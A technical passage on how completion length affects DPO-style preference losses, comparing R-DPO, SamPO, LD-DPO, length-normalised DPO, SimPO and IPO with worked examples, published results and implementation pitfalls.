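Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the choice of reference hardly matters and that the reference serves to keep the text coherent. This is hard to reconcile with the degenerate models of 2024. But Wu and Echarghaoui trained for only one pass over 5,000 pairs, and they measured only how often the policy ranked test pairs correctly, which a policy could do well while still writing nonsense.

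The best evidence for keeping a reference is still an experiment by Liu and colleagues, which removed it from the summed loss and otherwise changed only $\beta$, tuned separately for each version. On the Mistral model, DPO scored 16.25 with the reference and 12.84 without it. The harm was clearest in answer length, which averaged 205 tokens for the SFT model, 359 for DPO and 745 without the reference. Removing the reference raised the share of validation pairs ranked correctly from 60.5% to 69.7%, so it reduced the mismatch that Yuan and colleagues object to but still made the answers worse. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, but it suggests that correct ranking is a poor goal on its own, and that clipping or moving the offset is safer than deleting it.

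## How completion length enters the summed loss

Summed DPO tends to make a model's answers longer even with a reference model, as it did for the Mistral model in the 2024 experiment. People usually attribute this to "length bias", but they use the term for three different things.

### Three meanings of length bias

The term can mean that judges prefer longer answers. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) measured this on MultiPref, a dataset where four people judged each pair of answers. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won with log-odds of 0.99, or about 73% of the time. Some of that preference is reasonable because longer answers are sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes alone can't separate a real advantage of long answers from a taste for length that all the annotators share. To separate the two, one has to hold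 quality fixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this for reward models, which are trained to score answers, by comparing their scores for a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer to the same maths question.

Length bias can also mean that the chosen completions in a dataset are longer than the rejected ones. This often happens because judges prefer longer answers, but it would also happen if a wordy model wrote most of the good answers. The difference can be small. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports averages of 79.6 tokens for chosen and 75.7 for rejected completions in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), and 37.9 and 35.2 in TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries. The paper's DPO models, trained on these datasets, still wrote answers about twice as long as those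 in the data.

Finally, the term can refer to the loss itself. Summed DPO adds one log-ratio for every supervised token, so a longer completion contributes more terms to the margin and to the gradient. This would happen even if the judges had no preference about length and the chosen and rejected completions had the same average length.

### From raw probabilities to log-ratios

A token's probability is at most one, so its log-probability is at most zero, and each additional token normally lowers the completion's summed log-probability. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, a 50-token completion has a log-probability of −34.7 and a 200-token completion has a log-probability of −138.6. The longer completion is about $e^{104}$ times less likely, regardless of its quality.

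DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, summed over the same tokens, from the policy's, so both log-ratios start at zero whatever the completions' lengths.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, nevertheless base their theory on the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the raw probabilities of the two completions. These derivatives are inversely proportional to the probabilities. Since the longer completion usually has a far lower probability, they conclude that DPO concentrates on it. The algebra is correct, but training adjusts parameters, and the derivative of a probability with respect to the parameters is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. This factor cancels the inverse proportionality, so both log-probabilities get a coefficient of the same size, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, as in the gradient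 derived earlier.

A longer completion can have a larger summed log-ratio, whether positive or negative. If the log-ratio averages $a$ per token, its sum over $T$ tokens is $Ta$. Even if the token log-ratios were independent noise around zero, the typical size of the sum would grow with $\sqrt{T}$, so it would be twice as large for 200 tokens as for 50.

When the policy writes the text itself, the summed log-ratio tends to be positive and to rise as the text gets longer. This is because the expected log-ratio of the next token is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions, which is never negative. In *LaSeR* (2025), a reasoning model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, wrote 32 solutions to one competition problem, and in every solution the cumulative log-ratio against a base model rose with the number of tokens.

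Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in DPO models. Length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in implicit reward on the policies' own answers, but the correlation was weak or absent on the dataset's completions. They interpret this as DPO exploiting length outside its training distribution. But any policy that differs from its reference should show some of this correlation on its own text, so the result is weaker evidence of a fault than it appears.

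### A pair with unequal lengths

Suppose the chosen completion has 200 tokens with a log-ratio of +0.02 each, the rejected one has 50 tokens with −0.02 each, and $\beta = 0.1$. The summed log-ratios are 4.0 and −1.0, so the margin is $0.1 \times 5.0 = 0.5$. The chosen completion supplies 80% of the margin, although the log-ratios per token are equal in size. The gradient update favours raising the log-probabilities of its 200 tokens and lowering those of the 50 rejected tokens, all with the coefficient 0.038. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, divides each sum by its number of tokens because the summed margin depends on length. Here, that division would make the two contributions equal.

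Swapping the lengths gives log-ratios of 1.0 and −4.0 and the same margin of 0.5, so a longer chosen completion doesn't automatically inflate the margin. To see when it does, write $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the average log-ratios per token, $\delta = a_w - a_l$ for their difference and $c = (a_w + a_l)/2$ for the movement they share. Then

$$m = \beta\left[\delta\,\frac{T_w + T_l}{2} + c\,(T_w - T_l)\right].$$

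The term with $\delta$ measures how well the policy separates the two completions, multiplied by their average length. The term with $c$ rewards or penalises a shift that affects both completions equally. If every token in the example had a log-ratio of −0.02, the margin would be −0.3 with the long completion chosen and +0.3 with the short one chosen, even though the policy had not learned which was better.

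Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that summed DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen completion is longer than the rejected one and underestimates it when the chosen completion is shorter. By the formula, this is right when $c$ is positive and wrong when $c$ is negative.

Their experiment shows that length can matter a great deal. They took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each. The chosen completion was always longer than the rejected one in the first subset and always shorter in the second. The model's average over five benchmarks was 49.7 before DPO, 51.0 after training on the first subset and 40.6 after training on the second. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, it scored 37.9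 after training on the first subset and 6.0 after training on the second.

Based on the formula, the collapse may occur because lowering the probability of every token raises the margin when the rejected completion is always longer, and log-probabilities can fall without limit. But the subsets also contain different prompts and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

### Adding a length penalty

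Park and colleagues proposed the first of three remedies that leave the sums undivided. Their method, R-DPO, subtracts $\alpha$ times the number of tokens from the reward in the penalised objective. The derivation then goes through as before and adds one term to the margin:

$$m_{\text{R-DPO}} = m + \alpha\,(T_w - T_l).$$

The plus sign acts as a penalty because a larger margin means a smaller gradient. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the pair above has a margin of 2.0 and its coefficient falls from 0.038 to 0.012. With the lengths swapped, the margin is −1.0 and the coefficient rises to 0.073. R-DPO changes how much the policy learns from each pair but does not change the imbalance within the pair, so the chosen completion in the original pair still supplies 80% of the log-ratio difference.

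The added term is a constant for each pair, like the reference model's offset. R-DPO is equivalent to summed DPO with a reference score that is lower by $\alpha/\beta$ for every token. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each token is about 10% less likely under the reference. The initial loss is therefore 0.693 only for pairs of equal length.

Park and colleagues tested R-DPO with Pythia-2.8B on HH and TL;DR, using GPT-4 to compare its answers with the dataset's preferred ones. At the same $\beta$, the length penalty shortened the answers substantially and changed the win rate by less than the statistical error, which is a good result because GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher. They also compared penalised runs at a small $\beta$ with unpenalised runs at $\beta = 0.5$ that produced answers of similar length. The penalised runs had win rates almost 20% higher on HH and almost 15%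 higher on TL;DR. This is a less demanding test, because a $\beta$ of 0.5 restricts every change from the reference model, not only changes in length.

In a longer run on HH, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the SFT model's answers within the first tenth of an epoch. DPO's win rate peaked at that point, while the penalised model kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long.

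For TL;DR, Park and colleagues give $\alpha$ as 0.05 in one place and as 0.2 and 0.5 in another, so it is hard to know which value to copy. The right value also depends on the lengths in the data, because $\alpha$ multiplies a difference in token counts. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a gap of 10 tokens shifts the margin by 0.5 and a gap of 150 shifts it by 7.5. The larger shift almost removes a pair from training if its chosen completion is the longer one.

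### Sampling equal numbers of tokens

SamPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, makes the two sums equally long. It finds the length of the shorter completion, $T_m = \min(T_w, T_l)$, draws that many tokens at random from each completion and adds only their log-ratios, $h_{w,t}$ and $h_{l,t}$:

$$m_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta \sum_{t \in S_w} h_{w,t} - \beta \sum_{t \in S_l} h_{l,t}, \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = T_m.$$

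In the example, SamPO uses 50 of the 200 chosen tokens and all 50 rejected ones. The log-ratios are 1.0 and −1.0, the margin is 0.2, and each completion contributes half of it. The shared movement $c$ cancels on average, leaving a margin of $\beta\, T_m\, \delta$, but pairs in which both completions are long still have larger margins.

Sampling makes the sum noisy. If the log-ratios of the chosen completion's tokens had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of all being equal, the sampled sum would vary by about 1.2 from one draw to the next, which is more than its mean of 1.0. The chosen completion's tokens outside the sample also get no gradient at that step.

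On the UltraFeedback subset with shorter chosen completions, SamPO raised the benchmark average from 40.6 to 49.7, the level before preference training. This comparison holds the data fixed, so it is much better evidence that the summed loss caused the collapse. On the subset with longer chosen completions, SamPO made almost no difference.

### Discounting the excess

Liu, Bai and colleagues keep all the tokens but give less weight to those beyond the shorter completion's length. Their method, LD-DPO, replaces the policy's log-probability with

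$$\log \hat\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \le T_m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \rho \sum_{t > T_m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad 0 \le \rho \le 1.$$

They write $\alpha$ for the discount $\rho$. Setting $\rho = 1$ gives summed DPO, and setting $\rho = 0$ removes the excess from the loss. The discount depends only on a token's position, so it can apply to the final answer of a long solution as well as to padding.

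If the same discount applies to the reference model, $\rho = 0.5$ reduces the margin in the example from 0.5 to 0.35, and the chosen completion's share from 80% to 71%. But *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives the LD-DPO loss with an undiscounted reference, so the baseline no longer matches the policy's sum.

If both models initially give each token a probability of 0.5, the 150 excess tokens add $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 150 \times 0.693 = 5.2$ to the margin before any training. With the lengths swapped, they subtract 5.2. This version therefore also penalises length, initially by the same amount as R-DPO with $\alpha \approx 0.035$.

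Liu, Bai and colleagues found that the best $\rho$ for three instruction-tuned models was between 0.3 and 0.6. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers became shorter as $\rho$ fell from 1 to 0.5 and stayed about the same length below that, while quality peaked at 0.5. They take this as a sign that the later tokens of a long answer also carry preferences worth learning.

### How the remedies compare

The table combines results from Lu and colleagues with results from Liu, Bai and colleagues, all for models trained on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the average answer length in tokens.

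| Method | Tulu 2 13B (Lu and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Lu and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Liu, Bai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0; 262 | 22.9; 421 | 38.3; 326 |
| DPO | 15.0; 372 | 23.2; 422 | 40.2; 393 |
| R-DPO | 13.4; 250 | 27.4; 377 | 41.1; 318 |
| SamPO | 17.6; 339 | 32.0; 375 | 40.8; 368 |
| LD-DPO | – | – | 44.0; 308 |

Lu and colleagues label R-DPO "Length-normed DPO", although it doesn't divide by length. The two studies used different evaluation set-ups, so scores can only be compared within a column. SamPO's lead over DPO on the Llama model was 8.8 points in its inventors' experiment and 0.6 in the other study. LD-DPO had the best score on all six models that Liu, Bai and colleagues tried, with answers 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's. But they tried ten values of $\rho$ and list only one setting for R-DPO, so tuning may account for part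 of LD-DPO's lead.

More recent tests of R-DPO and SamPO are less favourable. Ferrara and colleagues trained two models on MultiPref, with three random seeds per method. They measured answer length and how accurately the implicit reward predicts the annotators' choices. They then subtracted the accuracy on pairs of similar length from the accuracy on pairs that differ greatly in length. A positive gap suggests the policy has learned to use length as a shortcut.

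| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, tokens | Qwen2.5-0.5B, gap | Llama-3.1-8B, tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT reference | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |

R-DPO removed most of the extra length, but the negative gap suggests it overcorrected. SamPO narrowed the gap, but its answers were clearly longer than DPO's on the small model and about equally long on the larger one. Balancing the number of terms doesn't remove a preference for length that is already in the labels. Ferrara and colleagues instead add a term like R-DPO's to the margin, but learn its size from the votes and apply it only when one answer is much longer. This removed about half of the length that DPO had added and brought the gap close to zero. Whether zero is the right target depends on how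 much of the annotators' preference reflects quality, which can't be determined from the votes.

R-DPO is also fragile. At $\alpha = 0.02$, which Ferrara and colleagues describe as the published strength, answers collapsed to 138 tokens and the policy used Markdown formatting more often than under DPO. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe a general risk that suppressing one shortcut can push the policy towards another. They demonstrated this using reinforcement learning with an explicit length penalty, which shortened answers but made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

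How R-DPO compares with DPO also depends on the starting model. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), R-DPO scored well below DPO on the ArenaHard benchmark when training began from an SFT model (28.7% against 38.5%) and slightly above it when training began from an instruction-tuned model (55.0% against 54.0%). *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) applied R-DPO in repeated rounds of DPO on newly generated answers and found only a limited reduction in length.

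## Dividing by the number of supervised tokens

R-DPO, SamPO and LD-DPO correct a sum of log-ratios, while length-normalised DPO replaces the sum with an average. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian et al., 2024) introduced the averaged version as LN-DPO, to shorten a model's answers while keeping the reference model.

### Definition and gradient

The method divides each completion's summed log-ratio by that completion's own number of supervised tokens. With $h_{w,t}$ and $h_{l,t}$ again standing for the log-ratios of single tokens, the margin is

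$$m_{\text{LN}} = \beta\left[\frac{1}{T_w}\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} h_{w,t} \;-\; \frac{1}{T_l}\sum_{t=1}^{T_l} h_{l,t}\right].$$

The loss on a pair is still $-\log \sigma(m_{\text{LN}})$, and it starts at 0.693 when the policy is a copy of the reference model. In the earlier notation, where $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-ratios and $\delta$ is their difference, the margin is $\beta\delta$. The margin no longer has a term with $c$, so the policy can't increase it by shifting the log-ratio of every token in both completions by the same amount.

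The earlier pair has 200 chosen tokens at +0.02 and 50 rejected tokens at −0.02. With $\beta = 5$, the margin is $5 \times 0.04 = 0.2$, and each completion contributes half of it. Swapping the lengths or doubling both would leave the margin at 0.2.

The division also enters the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m_{\text{LN}})\left[\frac{1}{T_w}\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \frac{1}{T_l}\sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right].$$

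In the example, each chosen token has the coefficient $5 \times 0.45 / 200 = 0.011$ and each rejected token has $5 \times 0.45 / 50 = 0.045$, so training pushes each rejected token down four times as hard as it pushes each chosen token up. The two completions have equal weight because the coefficients add up to 2.25 on both sides, whereas under summed DPO they added up to 7.5 for the chosen completion and 1.9 for the rejected one. If a single wrong digit made an answer worse, the same wrong digit would have a coefficient of 0.045 in a 50-token answer and about 0.002 in a 1,000-token solution.

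### What to count

The divisor has to be the number of tokens whose log-ratios are in the sum. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) define it this way in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, for a loss they implemented in NVIDIA's NeMo-RL training library. They count the response tokens and the token that ends the response, but not the prompt or the padding.

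Code can easily divide by something other than the number of supervised tokens, such as the length of the whole sequence. The table shows the effect on the example pair. The sums are 4.0 and −1.0 in every row, and only the divisors change.

| What the code counts | Divisors, chosen and rejected | Margin | Coefficient, chosen token | Coefficient, rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tokens | 200 and 50 | 0.200 | 0.011 | 0.045 |
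| Whole sequence, 50-token prompt | 250 and 100 | 0.130 | 0.009 | 0.023 |
| Whole sequence, 800-token prompt | 1,000 and 850 | 0.026 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Completions padded to 400 tokens | 400 and 400 | 0.063 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Supervised tokens plus 2,000 tokens of tool output in the chosen completion | 2,200 and 50 | 0.109 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

With an 800-token prompt, dividing by the length of the whole sequence cuts the margin from 0.2 to 0.026. It also brings back the imbalance that the division was meant to remove. A long prompt makes the two divisors nearly equal, so the loss behaves like summed DPO with a very small $\beta$, and the chosen completion again supplies 77% of the margin. Training strength then depends on prompt length. The coefficient on the rejected tokens is eight times larger after a 50-token prompt than after an 800-token one, a difference unrelated to the judge's preference.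 A higher learning rate can't correct this, because the error varies from pair to pair.

Padding causes a similar problem. A batch is a rectangular array, so software pads the shorter sequences with dummy tokens to match the longest. If the code divides by the padded length, both completions have the same divisor. The loss is then summed DPO again, with a $\beta$ that depends on the longest sequence in the batch, so reshuffling the data would change the weight of every pair.

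If truncation cuts the chosen completion from 200 tokens to 100, the divisor has to be 100, since dividing by 200 would halve the average. But dividing by 100 doubles the coefficient on the surviving tokens, and truncation usually removes the end of the answer. Khorasani and colleagues avoid this by giving the whole pair zero weight if either completion, together with its prompt, exceeds 4,096 tokens. In one of their datasets this excluded 354 of about 36,000 pairs. They also exclude completions with no response tokens left, since averaging would mean dividing by zero. *Limite 1B* reports a context of 65,536 tokens, long enough for every pair in its DPO stage.

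The end-of-text token belongs in both the sum and the count, because the policy generates it as part of the answer. Including it matters most for very short answers. A one-token answer followed by an end token has two supervised tokens, so leaving the end token out of the count but not the sum doubles the average. A common way to drop it by accident is to use the same token for padding and then mask every occurrence.

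Conversations with tools need more care because the completion contains text that the policy didn't write. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable mask for fine-tuning an assistant that controls robots and other devices. It keeps the assistant's reasoning, replies and actions in every turn. User messages, observations and tool results remain in the context, where they affect later predictions, but the loss skips them. The paper uses this mask for SFT, and it works equally well for DPO as long as the same mask determines both the sum and the count. In the last row of the table, the sum skips a 2,000-token tool result but the count includes it. Each chosen token therefore gets about one forty-fourth of the coefficient of a rejected one, and the policy would learn almost nothing from the better trajectory.

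When a completion has several assistant turns, the definition divides by the total number of supervised tokens across all of them. Averaging within each turn first and then across turns gives a different loss. If one turn has 10 supervised tokens and another has 190, averaging by turn would give each token in the short turn 19 times the coefficient of a token in the long one.

A developer can check which divisor a training library uses by giving its loss function an artificial batch with the log-ratios from the example and $\beta$ set to 5. The margin should be 0.2, and adding padding or masked tool output should not change it. The table lists the wrong values that other divisors produce, and a margin of 25 means the code is still summing the log-ratios.

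### Rescaling beta

Dividing by length makes the margin much smaller, so $\beta$ has to be larger. If both completions have $T$ tokens, the length-normalised loss with coefficient $\beta_{\text{LN}}$ is identical to summed DPO with $\beta = \beta_{\text{LN}}/T$. A value of 5 therefore matches the familiar 0.1 only at 50 tokens:

| Tokens in each completion | Summed $\beta$ equivalent to $\beta_{\text{LN}} = 5$ | Difference in summed log-ratios at a margin of 2 |
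|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 200 | 0.025 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 400 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 2,000 |

The last column shows how far the policy moves, relative to the reference model, before the modelled probability of the right choice reaches 88%. In each row this takes an average difference of 0.4 per token, so a policy that trains on long completions can move much further in total before the gradient becomes small. When the two completions differ in length, no single summed $\beta$ is equivalent, because the coefficient is $\beta_{\text{LN}}/T_w$ for the chosen completion and $\beta_{\text{LN}}/T_l$ for the rejected one.

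Suppose a developer switches on length normalisation and leaves $\beta$ at 0.1. For 200-token completions, this is the same as summed DPO with $\beta = 0.0005$. When the average difference reaches 0.4 per token, the margin is only 0.04 and the loss has fallen only from 0.693 to 0.673, so training would appear to have barely started. The policy may well be changing at normal speed, because AdamW largely cancels the constant factor in the gradient, as Kruzhilov found. But the weight $\sigma(-m)$ stays close to one half on every pair, so the loss no longer reduces the gradient on pairs that the policy already orders correctly. Rafailov and colleagues reported that training without this weighting could make a model degenerate.

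*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* likewise notes, in an ablation, that adding length normalisation effectively reduces $\beta$. A comparison of the summed and averaged losses at the same $\beta$ therefore varies both the length normalisation and the effective $\beta$.

To set the new coefficient, Khorasani and colleagues average the two response lengths within each pair, take the median over the training set and multiply it by 0.05, the $\beta$ they use with summed log-probabilities. The median is 364.5 tokens for HelpSteer3 and 272 for its predecessor HelpSteer2, which gives coefficients of 18.225 and 13.6. By this rule, a developer who usually sets $\beta$ to 0.1 and whose responses have about 300 tokens would start at 30.

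Other published values are lower. *Limite 1B* reports $\beta = 5$ with a peak learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, for 140 updates of 128 pairs each. The pairs are solutions to mathematical problems, written by two models in reasoning mode. These can run to thousands of tokens, and at 5,000 tokens the equivalent summed $\beta$ is 0.001. Chen and colleagues also used $\beta = 5$ for OLMo 2, but the two settings are equivalent only if the completions in both projects are about equally long.

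*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) fine-tunes the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B with a $\beta$ of 0.5 and an added SFT loss. The published coefficient of 18.225 is about 36 times as large, but much of that difference may come from the length of the text. One group of pairs in the 2026 paper consists of tool calls about 7.5 words long. If such a call has around 10 tokens, the equivalent summed $\beta$ is 0.05, the value from which Khorasani and colleagues started.

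### The lost link to the KL penalty

With length normalisation, the derivation from the KL-penalised objective no longer holds, so Khorasani and colleagues describe their rescaled coefficient as matching the size of the margin, not as an equivalent KL penalty.

To see what changes, suppose that the data are unlimited, the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the policy can represent any distribution. Training then makes the implicit reward equal to the true reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. For the length-normalised loss this means $r(x,y) = \beta h_\theta(x,y)/T_y + C(x)$, where $T_y$ is the length of $y$, and solving for the policy gives

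$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{T_y\,\big(r(x,y) - C(x)\big)}{\beta}\right).$$

In the original solution, the prompt's term was a common factor, $1/Z(x)$, so it cancelled from the odds between completions. Here the term is multiplied by the completion's length, so it affects the odds between completions of different lengths.

The toy prompt from the derivation, where A has one token and BC and BD have two, shows the difference. Setting $\beta_{\text{LN}} = 2$ matches a summed $\beta$ of 1 for the two-token completions.

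| Completion | Reward | Reference model | Summed DPO, $\beta = 1$ | Length-normalised DPO, $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.280 |
| BC | 1 | 0.300 | 0.292 | 0.256 |
| BD | 2 | 0.200 | 0.529 | 0.464 |

Both policies fit the preferences perfectly, and both have implicit rewards that differ by exactly 0, 1 and 2, but the length-normalised policy writes the worst completion, A, 28% of the time instead of 18%. A has a single token, so its log-ratio keeps the full coefficient of 2, and a smaller change in its probability accounts for its low reward. In general, length normalisation holds short completions closer to the reference model than long ones. If A had been the best completion, the same effect would have kept the policy from favouring it as much as the penalised objective would.

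One might try to rescue the derivation by penalising the average log-ratio per token instead of the KL divergence. Maximising the expected value of $r - \beta h/T$ gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta\, h_\theta(x,y)}{T_y} + \frac{\beta}{T_y} + C(x).$$

The middle term comes from differentiating $\pi \log \pi$. In the KL version it is $\beta$ and cancels, but here it depends on length. The correct margin for this objective would be $m_{\text{LN}} + \beta(1/T_w - 1/T_l)$, and in the running example the extra term is −0.075, against a margin of 0.2. Length-normalised DPO therefore approximately solves a different penalised problem, and the approximation is better when the completions are long or similar in length. However, the new penalty isn't a divergence. It can become negative when the policy moves probability from short completions to long ones, and it then rewards the policy for moving away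 from the reference model, so the method has to be justified by experiments.

### Shared openings

When two answers to a prompt start with the same words, the pushes on those words cancel exactly under summed DPO. Under length-normalised DPO they cancel only if the completions have the same length. Until the completions diverge, each token appears once in both averages, so its net coefficient is

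$$\beta\,\sigma(-m_{\text{LN}})\left(\frac{1}{T_w} - \frac{1}{T_l}\right).$$

This is negative whenever the rejected completion is shorter. Suppose that the 200-token chosen completion and the 50-token rejected one share their first 20 tokens. At the start of training, with $\beta = 5$ and a margin of zero, the coefficients are as follows (a positive number means that training raises the token's log-probability):

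| Tokens | Number | Coefficient on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen completion only | 180 | +0.0125 | +2.25 |
| Shared opening | 20 | −0.0375 | −0.75 |
| Rejected completion only | 30 | −0.0500 | −1.50 |

Training pushes the log-probability of each shared token down three times as hard as it pushes up that of each token found only in the chosen completion. This can lower the loss without teaching the policy anything about quality. If the log-probability of each shared token falls by 0.1, the chosen average drops by 0.01 and the rejected average by 0.04, so the margin rises to 0.15 and the loss falls to 0.621, but both completions become $e^2$ (about seven) times less likely. Swapping the lengths reverses the sign, so training raises the probability of the shared tokens instead.

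The size of this effect depends on the difference in length between the two completions. At the average lengths in Anthropic's HH data, 79.6 and 75.7 tokens, a shared token would have a coefficient of −0.0016, about 5% of the size of an ordinary chosen token's coefficient. The effect is large for pairs like the one above, and it accumulates if a dataset contains many such pairs with the same stock opening. Pairs in which the chosen completion is shorter have the opposite effect, so a balanced dataset would partly cancel it. A developer can also restore the exact cancellation by masking the shared opening in both the sums and the counts.

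Forgetting to mask the prompt is an extreme case of the same problem, because both completions in every pair share the prompt as their opening. Under summed DPO an unmasked prompt does no harm. With length normalisation, Roitman's warning that a developer who forgets the mask will train on the prompt's likelihood is justified. If the code includes an 800-token prompt in both the sums and the counts of the 200-token and 50-token completions, each prompt token gets a coefficient of only −0.0004, but the prompt's total is −0.35, more than twice the rejected completion's total of −0.15. Earlier assistant turns have the same effect if both completions follow from them and the mask keeps them.

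The difficulty hardly arises in the tool-call pairs of *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, where the rejected call has the same arguments as the chosen one but a randomly substituted tool name. The two calls have the same number of words, so everything before the name cancels, or nearly cancels if the names split into different numbers of tokens. For these pairs, length normalisation has almost the same effect as changing $\beta$. The paper uses it because of a second group, 447 pairs about style, on which the policy could otherwise succeed through length alone.

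### SimPO, and IPO on averages

Length-normalised DPO is easy to confuse with SimPO, which also averages over tokens. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define the margin as

$$m_{\text{SimPO}} = \frac{\beta}{T_w} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T_l} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma.$$

The constant $\gamma > 0$ is the lead that the chosen completion needs before the margin becomes positive. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5.

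Suppose the policy and the reference model both start with an average log-probability of −0.9 per token on the chosen completion and −0.7 on the rejected one. Length-normalised DPO starts with a margin of zero. With $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.375$, the values that Khorasani and colleagues selected for their SimPO baseline, SimPO starts with a margin of $2.5 \times (-0.2) - 1.375 = -1.875$ and a loss of 2.02. If training then brings both completions to −0.8, the length-normalised margin with $\beta = 5$ is 1, which counts as a clear preference for the chosen completion, although the policy assigns both the same average log-probability. SimPO's margin is still negative, at −1.375, and becomes positive only when the chosen completion's average log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.55.

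The two losses are closer in form than this suggests. Splitting the log-ratios in the length-normalised margin gives

$$m_{\text{LN}} = \beta\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{T_w} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{T_l}\right] - \beta\left[\frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{T_w} - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{T_l}\right],$$

which is SimPO with a separate target for each pair. The target is the reference model's own lead, −1 in the example. Wu and Echarghaoui describe this as an adaptive margin that gives more influence to pairs that the reference model already distinguishes clearly. That is true only when comparing pairs with the same policy gap. At the start of training the policy and the reference agree, and every pair has the same margin of zero.

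Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, start from DPO with a uniform reference model, as AlphaDPO does, but introduce the averages as a separate step. Without that step, the uniform model would still affect the loss. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and completions of 200 and 50 tokens, its offset in a summed loss would be about −1,760 before multiplying by $\beta$.

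The inventors of LN-DPO and SimPO disagree about whether to keep the reference model. Ahrabian and colleagues saw SimPO policies diverge drastically from the starting checkpoint, and they suggest LN-DPO where that could damage other abilities, although SimPO did better on most of their measures. Meng and colleagues found a low KL divergence without any reference model, and they attribute this to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models. Both observations can be right, because the loss alone doesn't determine how far a policy drifts. A reference model does limit drift in one way, because a pair gets less gradient once the policy has moved far enough from the reference on that pair. SimPO's gradient doesn't depend on where the policy started, and it stays large for any pair that hasn't reached the target margin.

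IPO is the other near neighbour. Meng and colleagues list it with summed log-ratios, but code can also apply the squared loss to averages:

$$\ell = \left(\delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

This version of IPO uses the same divisor as length-normalised DPO, so it also gives tokens unequal coefficients and pushes on openings that the two responses share. As in summed IPO, the loss pulls the policy back if it overshoots the target. With $\beta = 5$ the target is 0.1 per token, so the running example, at 0.04, is still below it.

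Averaging also changes the meaning of $\beta$ in IPO. With $\beta = 0.1$, summed IPO has a target of 5 for the entire completion. Averaged IPO with the same $\beta$ has a target of 5 per token, or 1,000 in total for two 200-token completions, which no sensible policy could reach. At that length, averaged IPO needs $\beta = 20$ to match the summed target. A reported IPO result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the code summed or averaged over tokens.

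### A shortcut through length

Dividing by length might also give the policy a new way to exploit length. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) observe in *REFA* that language models become more confident as a text goes on. On UltraFeedback, the average negative log-probability per token falls with length for the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. A loss such as SimPO's lowers the average log-probability of rejected completions. *REFA* argues that, because short texts already have lower averages, a policy can reduce the loss by ending bad answers early instead of learning why they are bad. The paper calls this the URSLA shortcut, for "uncertainty reduction with sequence length assertion".

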